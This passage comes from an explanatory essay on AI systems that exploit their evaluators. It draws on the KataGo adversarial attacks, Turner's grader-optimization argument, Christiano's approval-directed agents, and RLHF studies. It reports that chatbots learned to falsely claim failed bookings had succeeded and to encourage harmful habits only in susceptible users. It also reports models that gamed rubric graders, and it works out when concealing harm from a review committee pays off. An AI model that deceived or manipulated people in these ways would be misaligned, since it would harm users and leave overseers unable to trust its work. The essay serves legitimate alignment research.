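The experiments also show that a planner's model can fail when the evaluator changes. The second adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. Its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo. The first adversary's win rate against an older version of KataGo fell from more than 90% to around 22% as the adversary specialised in beating the newest version.

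The strategy transferred much better than the trained network. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against another KataGo-based program. Once someone has described a blind spot, others may be able to exploit it without a detailed model of the evaluator.

Access to the opponent's network mattered too. Wang and colleagues considered learning a model of KataGo from scratch, using only its moves. They expected this to take more than the tens of millions of steps that similar attacks had needed on simpler control tasks, which is already more than the number of votes a committee will ever produce.

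### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that searched even a little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

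Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They attacked two later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also put the June 2022 version through nine rounds in which an adversary learned a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. To check whether KataGo's network design caused the vulnerability, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

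| Program attacked | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 97% | not listed | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision-transformer program | not listed | 78% | 467% |

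The last computing figure looks high because the new program had little training and the figure includes training the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the new program took less computing than training the program itself.

Each row involves a different adversary, so the higher win rate against the May 2024 version does not show that KataGo had become easier to beat. But none of the defences removed the blind spot. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, concludes that the December 2023 version was harder to attack but still incompletely defended. A new kind of adversary, which got that version to give away two stones needlessly, won 91% of games at 512 visits, although it did worse when KataGo searched more.

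Defending against a known attack was much easier. In each of the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. The defence also made some new attacks less effective. One adversary was trained without using the intermediate rounds, with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

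Similarly, if the water committee started asking for fifty-year simulations, it would remove one blind spot but leave related ones, such as damage that the simulations don't cover.

The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how vulnerable current versions are. Tseng and colleagues thought that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and that the main obstacle was the resources needed to produce them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations where a trained system fails and doesn't need to train an adversary first. The paper presents it as faster than the method used on KataGo. Faster searches would help both defenders and attackers.

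### From Go to plan review

Go is a zero-sum game, so the adversary could win only if KataGo lost, while a water planner and its committee may both benefit from a water supply that works. The adversary also had only a fraction of KataGo's training, which left it no realistic prospect of beating a superhuman program by good play. Exploiting a weakness was by far the easier way to win. For a water planner, a sound plan may be the easier way to get approval. The Go results therefore show that a search with access to a very capable evaluator can find the evaluator's blind spots, but they don't provide an estimate of how often a planner would use them.

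The adversary also learned under unusually good conditions. Its opponent did not change during a match and had to keep playing, and every game ended in a clear win or loss. A committee, by contrast, can ask questions, postpone its vote or demand another simulation, and it votes too rarely for a planner to practise on it a million times.

Other differences make plan review harder to defend. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there, since an attacker has a limited set of legal moves and the programs play far better than people. A water plan thousands of pages long leaves much more room for mistakes than a Go board, and its reviewers have no comparable record of superhuman judgement.

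Human reviewers do not share all of a program's blind spots. Tseng and colleagues report that amateurs can defend against the attacks on KataGo almost every time. The adversary's search modeled its human opponents inaccurately, treating them as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the adversary would not have won many more games with a better model, because what it had learned was so specific to KataGo. An adversary trained against people from the start might still find human weaknesses.

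*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, argues that the risk of a system exploiting its evaluator depends on the system's ability, its incentive and its knowledge of the evaluator. The essay subjectively rates this risk as high when the evaluator's score is the training signal, because training then rewards exploitation directly. A single check at the end is harder to exploit, since the system may know only part of the test and cannot practise on it. An automated grader that scores millions of outputs during training is therefore much closer to KataGo's position than a committee that votes once on each plan is.

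## When does seeking approval become adversarial?

In a series of essays from 2022, Alex Turner argued that an agent whose goal is a high evaluation has a reason to look for its evaluator's mistakes, even if nobody gave it a hostile aim. A planner that wants the committee's approval might seem to want roughly what the committee wants, since the committee approves many good plans, and it is not the committee's opponent in the way that the Go adversary was KataGo's. By Turner's argument, it would still have a reason to look for the committee's mistakes.

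### Wanting the evaluation and wanting the thing evaluated

Turner's main example, which he returns to in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, is a mother whose child has been neglecting school. In this example, she can choose what the child will care about. If she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, she gets what Turner calls "value-child". If she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, she gets "evaluation-child".

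At first the two children behave alike, because a mother can judge a young child's plans quite well. The difference grows as the child gets cleverer and learns how she judges. In Turner's story, the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher if they put her son near the gym. Evaluation-child therefore studies a little less and spends more time at the gym. Value-child might notice the crush too, but it gives him no reason to change what he does.

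Applied to a planner and its evaluator, the argument has four steps:

1. The planner ranks plans by the evaluation it expects them to get, and by nothing else.
2. The evaluator misjudges some plans. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can check its judgement on all of them.
3. Some of the mistakes are large enough to put a bad plan above the best honest one.
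4. A planner that searches well enough finds such a plan and prefers it.

A better evaluator makes fewer mistakes, so the planner has to search harder to find them, but it is still searching for them. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they will not do so even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the planner.

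A planner whose goal is a working water supply may also choose a plan because of an error in its groundwater model. But it has no reason to look for plans that exploit such errors, since those plans would deliver less water.

The argument concerns what the trained agent wants, so it does not apply to every system that learned from evaluations. Developers can reward a planner with the committee's votes and end up with a planner that cares about water. The argument also does not require tampering with the evaluator. Even if the evaluator were hypothetical, such as a wise engineer who had thought for a year, a planner seeking that engineer's approval would still search for plans the engineer would overrate. Using ratings does not make someone a grader-optimizer. A person who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a rating to find a good day out. Turner's term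 would fit someone whose only aim was to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

Steps 3 and 4 can fail. An evaluator that gives full marks to one exact plan and zero to all others cannot be fooled, but then the evaluator has already done the planning. Turner's claim is about plans the evaluator could not have specified itself, which are the plans people want an AI planner for. A critic also pointed out that the evaluator can make mistakes as long as the planner cannot exploit them. KataGo's losses to a much weaker player are a reason not to rely on this.

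### What the critics disputed

Most of the objections came in the discussion under the essays. The most basic was that goals other than an evaluation can also go wrong. Value-child is safe because his mother has somehow given him exactly the values she intended. She might instead have produced a child who values working hard at challenging things, and he would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades.

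The water planner could go wrong in the same way. If its developers rewarded it in simulations where a full reservoir nearly always meant that everyone had water, it might come to value full reservoirs. It would then seek the committee's approval only as a means to that end. The committee would object to a plan that kept the reservoir full by cutting off the farms, so the planner would have a reason to hide that part. A slightly wrong direct goal can therefore also make a planner work against its reviewers.

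Turner replied that values can work despite imperfections, while evaluators under heavy search cannot. *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* compares two students, one motivated slightly more by grades and the other slightly more by learning. They make different choices from day to day, but both do well at school. Turner describes values as influences on decisions, built up from thousands of small learned rules, so losing one rule seldom changes what a person cares about. But when a planner searches for the plan an evaluator rates highest, one badly overrated plan is enough to make the evaluation fail.

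The critics accepted that a missing rule does little damage, but they worried about a rule that points at the wrong thing. If a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds and rewards an agent for producing them, the agent may come to value pictures. Turner himself says in the essay that a very powerful agent with irrelevant values would be disastrous. His two students show that small differences in values can be harmless, but not that training will keep the differences small. The comparison between the two kinds of goal then depends on which is easier to instil well enough, which neither side had measured.

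Another objection was that search over plans may be too useful to give up. Considering more options generally leads to better choices, and a developer who declines to build systems that search widely may lose out to one who doesn't. Turner answered that he objects to searching the whole space of plans for the highest evaluation, not to planning itself. He objects because the designer then has to protect the evaluator against a search that the designer chose to run. An agent that reflects on its own thinking would avoid this, because it can predict that a certain kind of search will mostly turn up plans that mislead it, and search elsewhere. For example, a planner that knows its cost model is unreliable for very large dams could decide not to consider them.

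That works for weaknesses the planner knows about. The critics pointed out that people also choose what to think about, yet still talk themselves into crazy ideologies often enough to matter. Turner replied that in most such cases somebody had designed the idea to win people over, but he conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

Charitable funders face a similar problem. They read proposals from people who want their money, some of whom will say whatever works, and they respond by getting better at checking. Turner thinks this is right for funders, because the applicants already exist, but someone designing an AI system from scratch can choose not to build one that behaves like those applicants. This is a good reason to prefer a planner that cares about water, provided that developers know how to make one. If they don't, the committee faces the same problem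 as the funders.

Turner also observed that people rarely run anything like an exhaustive search, and that he usually considers at most three plans himself. The critics replied that a short list is not safe in itself, because it matters how the planner comes up with the plans on it. A planner trained on the committee's votes may have picked up habits that already shape its first three drafts.

Turner largely agreed, and made this part of his case. An animal-welfare campaigner and a business owner come up with different plans before they rate any, because their different concerns have shaped what occurs to them. Similarly, a planner that had been rewarded for high grades would have picked up ideas about the grader, and "study how the grader works" might be among the first plans it thinks of. A planner that had come to care about diamonds or water would have had fewer chances to develop such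 ideas. The critics said that this moves the argument from the agent's goal to its training history, and that the essays contrast the two children without explaining how either got that way.

### Modelling the evaluator is not the dividing line

The discussion also exposed a difficulty with the term "grader-optimization". *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* sketches, in simplified code, a planner that values diamonds. The planner starts with an empty plan and proposes changes one at a time. Part of the program estimates how good each change's consequences would be in terms of diamonds, and the planner keeps the changes that improve the estimate. Critics asked why this is not grader-optimization, since it looks like a search for plans that get a high output from an internal evaluator.

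A planner can model its evaluator without being adversarial, so this alone does not distinguish a grader-optimizer from the diamond planner. Turner's careful agents avoid plans that would fool their own judgement, which requires them to know something about how their judgement fails. A water planner that knows its cost model exaggerates the benefits of large dams is modeling a flaw in an evaluator, and it uses that knowledge to avoid plans that exploit the flaw.

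A more promising answer depends on how the evaluator would score a plan to fool it. An evaluator that counts expected diamonds gives a low score to the plan "find a way to trick the diamond counter", because tricking the counter makes no diamonds. If plans are instead scored by the reading they will produce on the counter, the same trick scores well. Turner did not accept this as the definition, and after several attempts he said he had no satisfactory one. His closest attempt was that a grader-optimizer makes plans about what the evaluator will output, whereas other agents only use an evaluator to judge plans about something else.

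The missing definition matters because Turner wanted to rule out whole families of proposals, including those in which an AI system seeks a human overseer's approval. His critics replied that they could not tell whether such systems belong in the category, or whether belonging would make them dangerous.

### The case for approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, who also worked on the early experiments with human preferences, developed the best-known proposal of this kind in the 2010s. *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely gives an actual rating, and Arthur's predictions can assume that Hugh had several hours, powerful computers or a team of assistants.

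The essay contrasts this with giving Arthur a goal. An agent with a goal looks for actions that will bring about an outcome, and may take steps that nobody would approve of. Arthur considers only Hugh's opinion of the next step. He loses some ability as a result, because he acts well only where an action looks good to both of them. If Hugh plays chess badly, Arthur will play moves that Hugh thinks are good. The essay's proposed solution is for Hugh to judge very small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, so that billions of simple judgements might add up to play that Hugh could not manage himself.

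The essay's main safety claim is that mistakes in the set-up do limited damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does sloppy work and somebody notices. A system with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the error from the people who would correct it. The essay allows for one exception, where Hugh approves of actions that conceal the problem.

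Christiano also anticipates Turner's objection. He grants that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might discover actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. The remedy is to apply the same rule to Arthur's thinking. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for actions that he misjudges. The committee might well pass a summary with a flat five-year chart, but its members would object if they saw the planner working out which charts they tend to misread in its favour.

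This protection depends on predicting Hugh's view of each step of the reasoning, including steps he may find hard to follow. It also depends on building a capable agent without lower-level goals of its own, such as making accurate predictions or getting high ratings by whatever means work. The essay calls this probably the most important open question about the proposal. It adds that developers who choose an agent by testing its behaviour would have little control over its internal workings, so an agent that maximized approval in the tests might not do so elsewhere.

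Turner counted approval-directed agents among the grader-optimizers. He thought the problem would be mild if Arthur had only a few possible actions, since there would be little room for a misleading one. But if an action can be a three-paragraph text, he expected a clever agent to find texts that Hugh would badly overrate. Turner has in mind an agent that searches freely and then predicts how Hugh would rate the results. Christiano's answer is to have Hugh judge the search too.

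Relying on the overseer's present judgement also rules out many deceptions. *Act-based approval-directed agents* gives the example of someone who takes pride in his honesty and would love the approval of a friend he admires, who also prizes honesty. He could perhaps get it by tricking the friend into thinking him honest, but imagining what the friend would think of the trick puts him off, even if he is sure it would work. The essay treats this as evidence that a mind with this motive is possible. It does not claim that the motive always prevails over others, and it offers no method for building such a mind.

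This helps with deceptions the overseer would recognize if he saw the plan. It helps much less with consequences he would not recognize, since even a perfect prediction of his judgement includes his blind spots. Evaluation-child consults the mother's present judgement, as he imagines it, and still ends up near the gym. So an approval-directed planner might never deceive the committee and still bring it plans with hidden harms.

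### When concealment pays

How an overseer rates mistakes also affects what the planner will risk. In an example from Christiano's essay, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, Arthur will drive across, because that is 99% likely to be the best action. The essay recommends a very bad rating for driving onto an unsafe bridge and only a small deduction for too much caution. If caution is rated 0.9 and a collapse is rated $-L$, Arthur stays off the bridge when $0.99 - 0.01L < 0.9$, or $L > 9$.

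The same arithmetic applies to a planner deciding whether to hide a harm. Let approval be worth 1 to the planner and an ordinary rejection 0. The planner has a safe but expensive design, which it can describe fully and which has a 0.7 chance of approval. It also has the cheap design that dries out the wells in year twelve, which the committee will approve unless it detects the harm. If the committee does detect it, the planner loses the approval and pays a penalty $L$ as well. With a probability of detection $d$, the planner can expect

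$$(1-d)\cdot 1 + d\cdot(-L) = 1 - d(1+L)$$

from concealment. A planner that cares only about approval will conceal the harm if this exceeds 0.7, which means

$$d < \frac{0.3}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1, concealment pays if the chance of detection is below 0.15. With a penalty of 5, it pays only below 0.05. The table gives the same threshold for other approval rates:

| Chance that the honest plan is approved | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5 |
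|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.017 |

At a penalty of 1, raising the honest plan's chance of approval from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the threshold to 0.05. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 instead would have the same effect. A committee that often rejects sound, openly described plans makes concealment more attractive, however strict it is about the harms it finds.

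A planner's decision to conceal a harm depends on its own estimate of the chance that the committee will detect the harm in that particular plan. Suppose harms come in ten equally common kinds, and the committee always catches nine of them but never catches slow damage to groundwater. Its average detection rate is 90%. With a penalty of 1, a planner that knows only this average expects a payoff of $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$ from concealment, so it submits the honest plan. A planner that knows the committee misses groundwater damage expects a payoff of 1 from concealing it, so the committee's high average does not deter it.

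Larger penalties only partly make up for this. If the planner puts the chance of detection at 2%, the penalty has to exceed 14 to deter it. At 0.1% it has to exceed 299, and at zero no penalty is large enough. Random audits could raise the chance of detection inside a blind spot, because they do not depend on a reviewer becoming suspicious.

The planner's estimate can also be wrong. If it puts the chance of detection at 2% when the real chance is 50%, it will try to conceal the harm, and half of its attempts will succeed. Conversely, a committee with a reputation for catching harm may deter concealment that it could not have detected. Delay also weakens deterrence. The farmers will certainly notice in year twelve that their wells are dry, but this counts towards $d$ only if the planner can still be penalized then and cares about a penalty so far off.

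So far the planner has cared only about approval. If it also cares about the farms, like Turner's value-child, an approved plan with dry wells is worth less to it, say $1-h$. When $h$ is 0.3 or more, the planner gains nothing by concealing the harm, even if it is certain that nobody will find out. Its concern for the farms doesn't have to be perfect or even very strong, as long as it outweighs what the planner would gain by hiding the harm. If the honest plan had a 0.9 chance of approval, an $h$ of 0.1 would be enough.

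A planner with an aim of its own can be harder to deter than one that wants only approval. The planner that values full reservoirs might value an approved honest plan half as much as the plan it wants. Concealment then has the higher expected value if $1 - d(1+L)$ exceeds 0.35, so at a penalty of 1, the $d$ needed to deter it rises from 0.15 to 0.325.

All these figures assume a planner that compares expected payoffs. A reward-seeking model might do something similar, but blind search doesn't, and neither does a planner that habitually leaves out late damage. Announcing a larger penalty would not change what either does, although penalties applied during training could change the planner's habit.

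### Adversarial intent and adversarial effect

Approval-seeking can do damage without any intent to deceive, so it helps to distinguish adversarial intent from adversarial effect. A planner has adversarial intent if it knows that the evaluator will misjudge a plan and relies on that misjudgement to get the plan approved. How it chooses plans has an adversarial effect if concealed harms are more common among its approved plans than among the plans it chose from.

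Planners often exploit gaps in review without intending to. The simulated robot that only seemed to grasp its object is one example. Blind search is another, whenever a plan scores higher because of harms that reviewers miss. A planner that predicts the committee's votes but not what happens to the wells can do this too.

A planner can also intend to mislead its reviewers and fail. It may hide the late damage but misjudge how carefully one committee member reads simulations, so the committee rejects the harmful plan and learns something important about the planner.

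One way to tell the two apart is to inform the planner of the harm. Suppose engineers tell it that the wells will run dry in year twelve, and it knows the committee is unaware of this. A planner that wants a working water supply will change the design or put the damage on page one. A planner that wants only approval has no reason to do either, since the predicted votes are the same as before. If it leaves the damage out, it is knowingly relying on the committee's mistake. It had no adversarial intent before it learned about the wells, and it has some now, even though its goal has not changed.

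Turner's argument therefore depends less on a precise definition of a grader-optimizer. A planner can model its evaluator in detail without working against it, and a planner that merely wants approval can be harmless if it doesn't know of the evaluator's mistakes or can't exploit them. The conflict begins when the planner knows of a mistake it can exploit and cares more about the approval it would gain than about the consequences. More capable planners are likely to know of more mistakes, which is why Turner expects the two children to become less alike as they grow up.

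The farmers' wells run dry in either case, so only the effect matters to them. Intent matters more once the committee discovers its error. If the five-year chart was the simulation's default, asking for fifty years exposes the problem, and a planner that aims to make the wells last has good reason to help find others. A planner that had been relying on the short chart to win approval would look for plans whose damage a fifty-year simulation leaves out.

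## Does training for approval produce better work or work that only looks better?

Training for approval can widen the gap between approval and quality even when nobody intends to build a planner that models its evaluator. Training reinforces whatever scored well, including work the evaluator overrated. When the average score rises during training, the work may have improved, or the evaluator may be overrating it more than before.

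The overestimation and underestimation errors that Lang and colleagues define make it possible to split the rise exactly. Write $J$ for a policy's average true return, $J_{obs}$ for the average as it appears to the evaluator, and $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $\bar{E}^{-}$ for the average overestimation and underestimation errors. Then

$$J_{obs} = J + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}.$$

Approval training raises the evaluator's rating of the work. It can do this by improving the work, or by leading the evaluator to overrate it more or underrate it less.

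### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a trained policy with the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher than the best policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the best policy's. An overjustifying policy informs the evaluator, but it gives up more true return than the information is worth.

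The paper's example of deceptive inflation is the assistant that suppresses error messages. Its example of overjustification is an assistant that installs a package which prints nothing when the installation succeeds. If the user suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the step, training on the user's feedback teaches the assistant to print a long log that the user would rather not see. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser on last week's work, when spending fifteen minutes on it would have left time to discuss what to do next.

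The water committee could run into both failures. Suppose its planner can submit any of these plans:

| Plan | Score with full knowledge | Score from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design, briefly described | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Design with late damage and a five-year chart | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Sound design with a costly test well that only reassures the members | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Training on the committee's scores would favour the late damage (deceptive inflation) or the unnecessary test well (overjustification) over the best plan.

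Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur whenever approval and true value favour different policies. Suppose policy A has the highest apparent return, $J_{obs}$, but policy B has the highest true return, $J$. A then has a higher $J_{obs}$ and a lower $J$ than B, so its overestimation error minus its underestimation error, $\bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$, must be higher than B's. This requires A to have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification, or both.

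The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest apparent return. It doesn't quantify the errors. It also doesn't cover the early stages of training, when doing better work may be the easiest way for a poor system to raise its score. Despite its name, deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive.

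A training method can correct part of the problem if it accounts for what the evaluator sees and believes. In four small tests, the ordinary method never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, where a successful installation looked the same with and without error suppression, so the evaluator's feedback could not show which was better.

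### Human judges with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training for approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects human judgement in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another to write programs.

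The reading task used two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments like those in the task, and the other had learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, a program was rewarded for passing the two simplest of the supplied tests, which averaged 34 per problem. This reward was designed to imitate human reviewers, who in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own. It matched the reviewers' verdicts almost as well as they matched each other's, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between reviewers.

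Human reviewers then judged the models' output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
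|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of these settings. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

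After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. In one example, a wrong program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the task's tests. The version written before training passed 58.3% of the task's tests, but it was easier to reject because its error was obvious.

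Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. This raised correctness, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading-comprehension model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to explain it, and readers often marked themselves unsure. Lang and colleagues call this kind of error underestimation, and it can hide a real improvement.

### The dispute over the reading experiment

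In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious faults in the code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, about 86–88% lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When the critics reproduced the original training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

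They then repeated the training with the full story available to both the policy and the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. They reported no reward hacking in that run, but they defined it as reward going up while accuracy goes down. A model that became more persuasive without becoming less accurate would not meet that definition.

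The critics repeated only one of the three settings, and without human judges. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also truncated, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They said that truncation is common in training software, and that a reward model without the story represents people who have no time to check long references.

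The critics are right that a developer would not normally train a reading model this way, so the reading results are weak evidence about ordinary training. But they show what can happen when the evaluator cannot check the work, and the water committee, with its twenty-page summary, is nearly in that position. The corrected run shows that the outcome changes a lot when the evaluator can check, because giving the right answer then becomes a good way to earn the reward. The programming result is less affected by the faults, so it is better evidence that training against a weak check can mislead people.

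The effect on approved work also depends on how much of the submitted work is wrong. In the reading task, reviewers' approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Suppose they approve 80% of correct answers in both cases. If half of all answers are wrong, the wrong share of approved answers rises from 37% to 47%. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, it rises from 0.6% to 0.9%.

### Learning which users to mislead

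The critics did not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They said that production systems trained on users' reactions, which they distinguished from paid judges' verdicts, had already misled people. One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had worked on an experiment with simulated users, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024).

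A language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process. The chatbot started as a safety-trained model that behaved well almost everywhere, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of booking.

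In another setting, users described problems such as gambling or drug use to a chatbot, as they might to a therapist. The researchers made a small minority of users susceptible, meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful habit, while everyone else rewarded sound advice. Each user came with a short background that hinted that they were trusting or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

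A chatbot cannot get this result by learning what users like on average. Suppose encouragement earns 0.9 from a susceptible user and 0.1 from anyone else, while sound advice earns 0.2 and 0.9 (invented figures). If the chatbot treats everyone alike, sound advice averages 0.886 and encouragement only 0.116. It can reach 0.900 by encouraging only the susceptible 2%. If it is unsure about a user and puts the probability of susceptibility at $g$, encouragement pays when

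$$0.9g + 0.1(1-g) > 0.2g + 0.9(1-g),$$

which means $g > 0.53$. The base rate of 0.02 is far too low, so the chatbot needs evidence about the particular person it is talking to.

The policy must therefore track how this user judges, so in a minimal sense it models the individual evaluator. This model may be only a learned link between signs of a trusting character and encouraging replies, with no explicit prediction of a rating. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue. When they had the chatbot reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so its reasoning doesn't show whether it was predicting ratings.

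The chatbot could also tell susceptible users from others through the conversation alone. In a follow-up, both kinds of user started with identical descriptions and first messages, yet the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid judges are less exposed to this kind of targeting, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer. It can exploit only mistakes that many judges share. The water committee is more like the users, since the same few people vote every month and ten years of minutes may show which of them never asks about groundwater.

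The usual checks often failed. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for telling users what they want to hear. Safety examples reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. But the booking assistant then learned to steer users away from booking instead of claiming false success, and this was harder to detect.

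All of this happened with simulated users, in partly unrealistic situations. The researchers wanted to show that this behaviour can emerge, and they make no claim about how often it does. It also emerged in another developer's models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

### Training against rubrics

Much of the 2026 work concerns models trained on rubric scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while true quality stays level or falls. The biases it names include preferences for long answers and for answers that certify their own quality.

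Such a bias can lead the grader to credit a criterion that the response does not meet. But a grader can also apply the rubric correctly and still reward worse work if the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this problem in a medical training run with a strong grader. A panel of three frontier models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The paper's explanation is that a model can meet the listed criteria while unlisted qualities, such as factual precision and relevance, get worse.

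Both problems appear in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained a model for clinical consultation. The model's coverage score rose by five points, but its appropriateness score fell by 28, to less than half the untrained model's level. The loss showed up only on criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. Judges working without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. Those from one model family did so in about two-thirds of pairs, and those from another in nearly all. The grading errors grew as well. Before training, the training grader's model family passed answers that a model from another developer failed on about a quarter of all the physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half.

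These comparisons rely on one language model to correct another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a method that, according to *RubricArmor*, hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step. The paper explains why an imperfect second grader can still be useful. A fixed bias shifts all of a grader's scores by the same amount, so it cannot make one grader's scores fall during training while the other's rise. A bias that grows as answers change could. For example, a judge that penalizes long answers would take off more and more points as a model's answers got longer.

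*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of missing content. It compares two recipes for training models on science questions, both ending in the same kind of rubric-based reinforcement learning. In the first stage of one recipe, the smaller model copied complete answers from a larger model that had the rubric and instructions to maximize the score. In the first stage of the other, the smaller model wrote its own answers and learned which next words the larger model, again with the rubric, gave a high probability. The smaller model never saw the rubric in either recipe.

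As training went on, the model that had started by copying claimed more and more often that its responses met the rubric. Late in training, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it described a complete derivation of at least 7,000 words, said the response met the rubric criteria, and got full marks. A response from the model trained with the other recipe gave actual formulas and scored 0.648. The researchers then had the same grader mark the flagged responses again, with instructions not to give credit for claims alone. The copying recipe's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

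The larger model's answers may have contained such claims alongside real content. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the smaller model copied the claims and that reinforcement learning then strengthened this behavior because the grader accepted the claims as evidence. In that case, the smaller model would be following a learned habit rather than seeking reward. In a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score, the model learned to write outlines of answers, which also got credit without the required content.

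### Where scores and quality rose together

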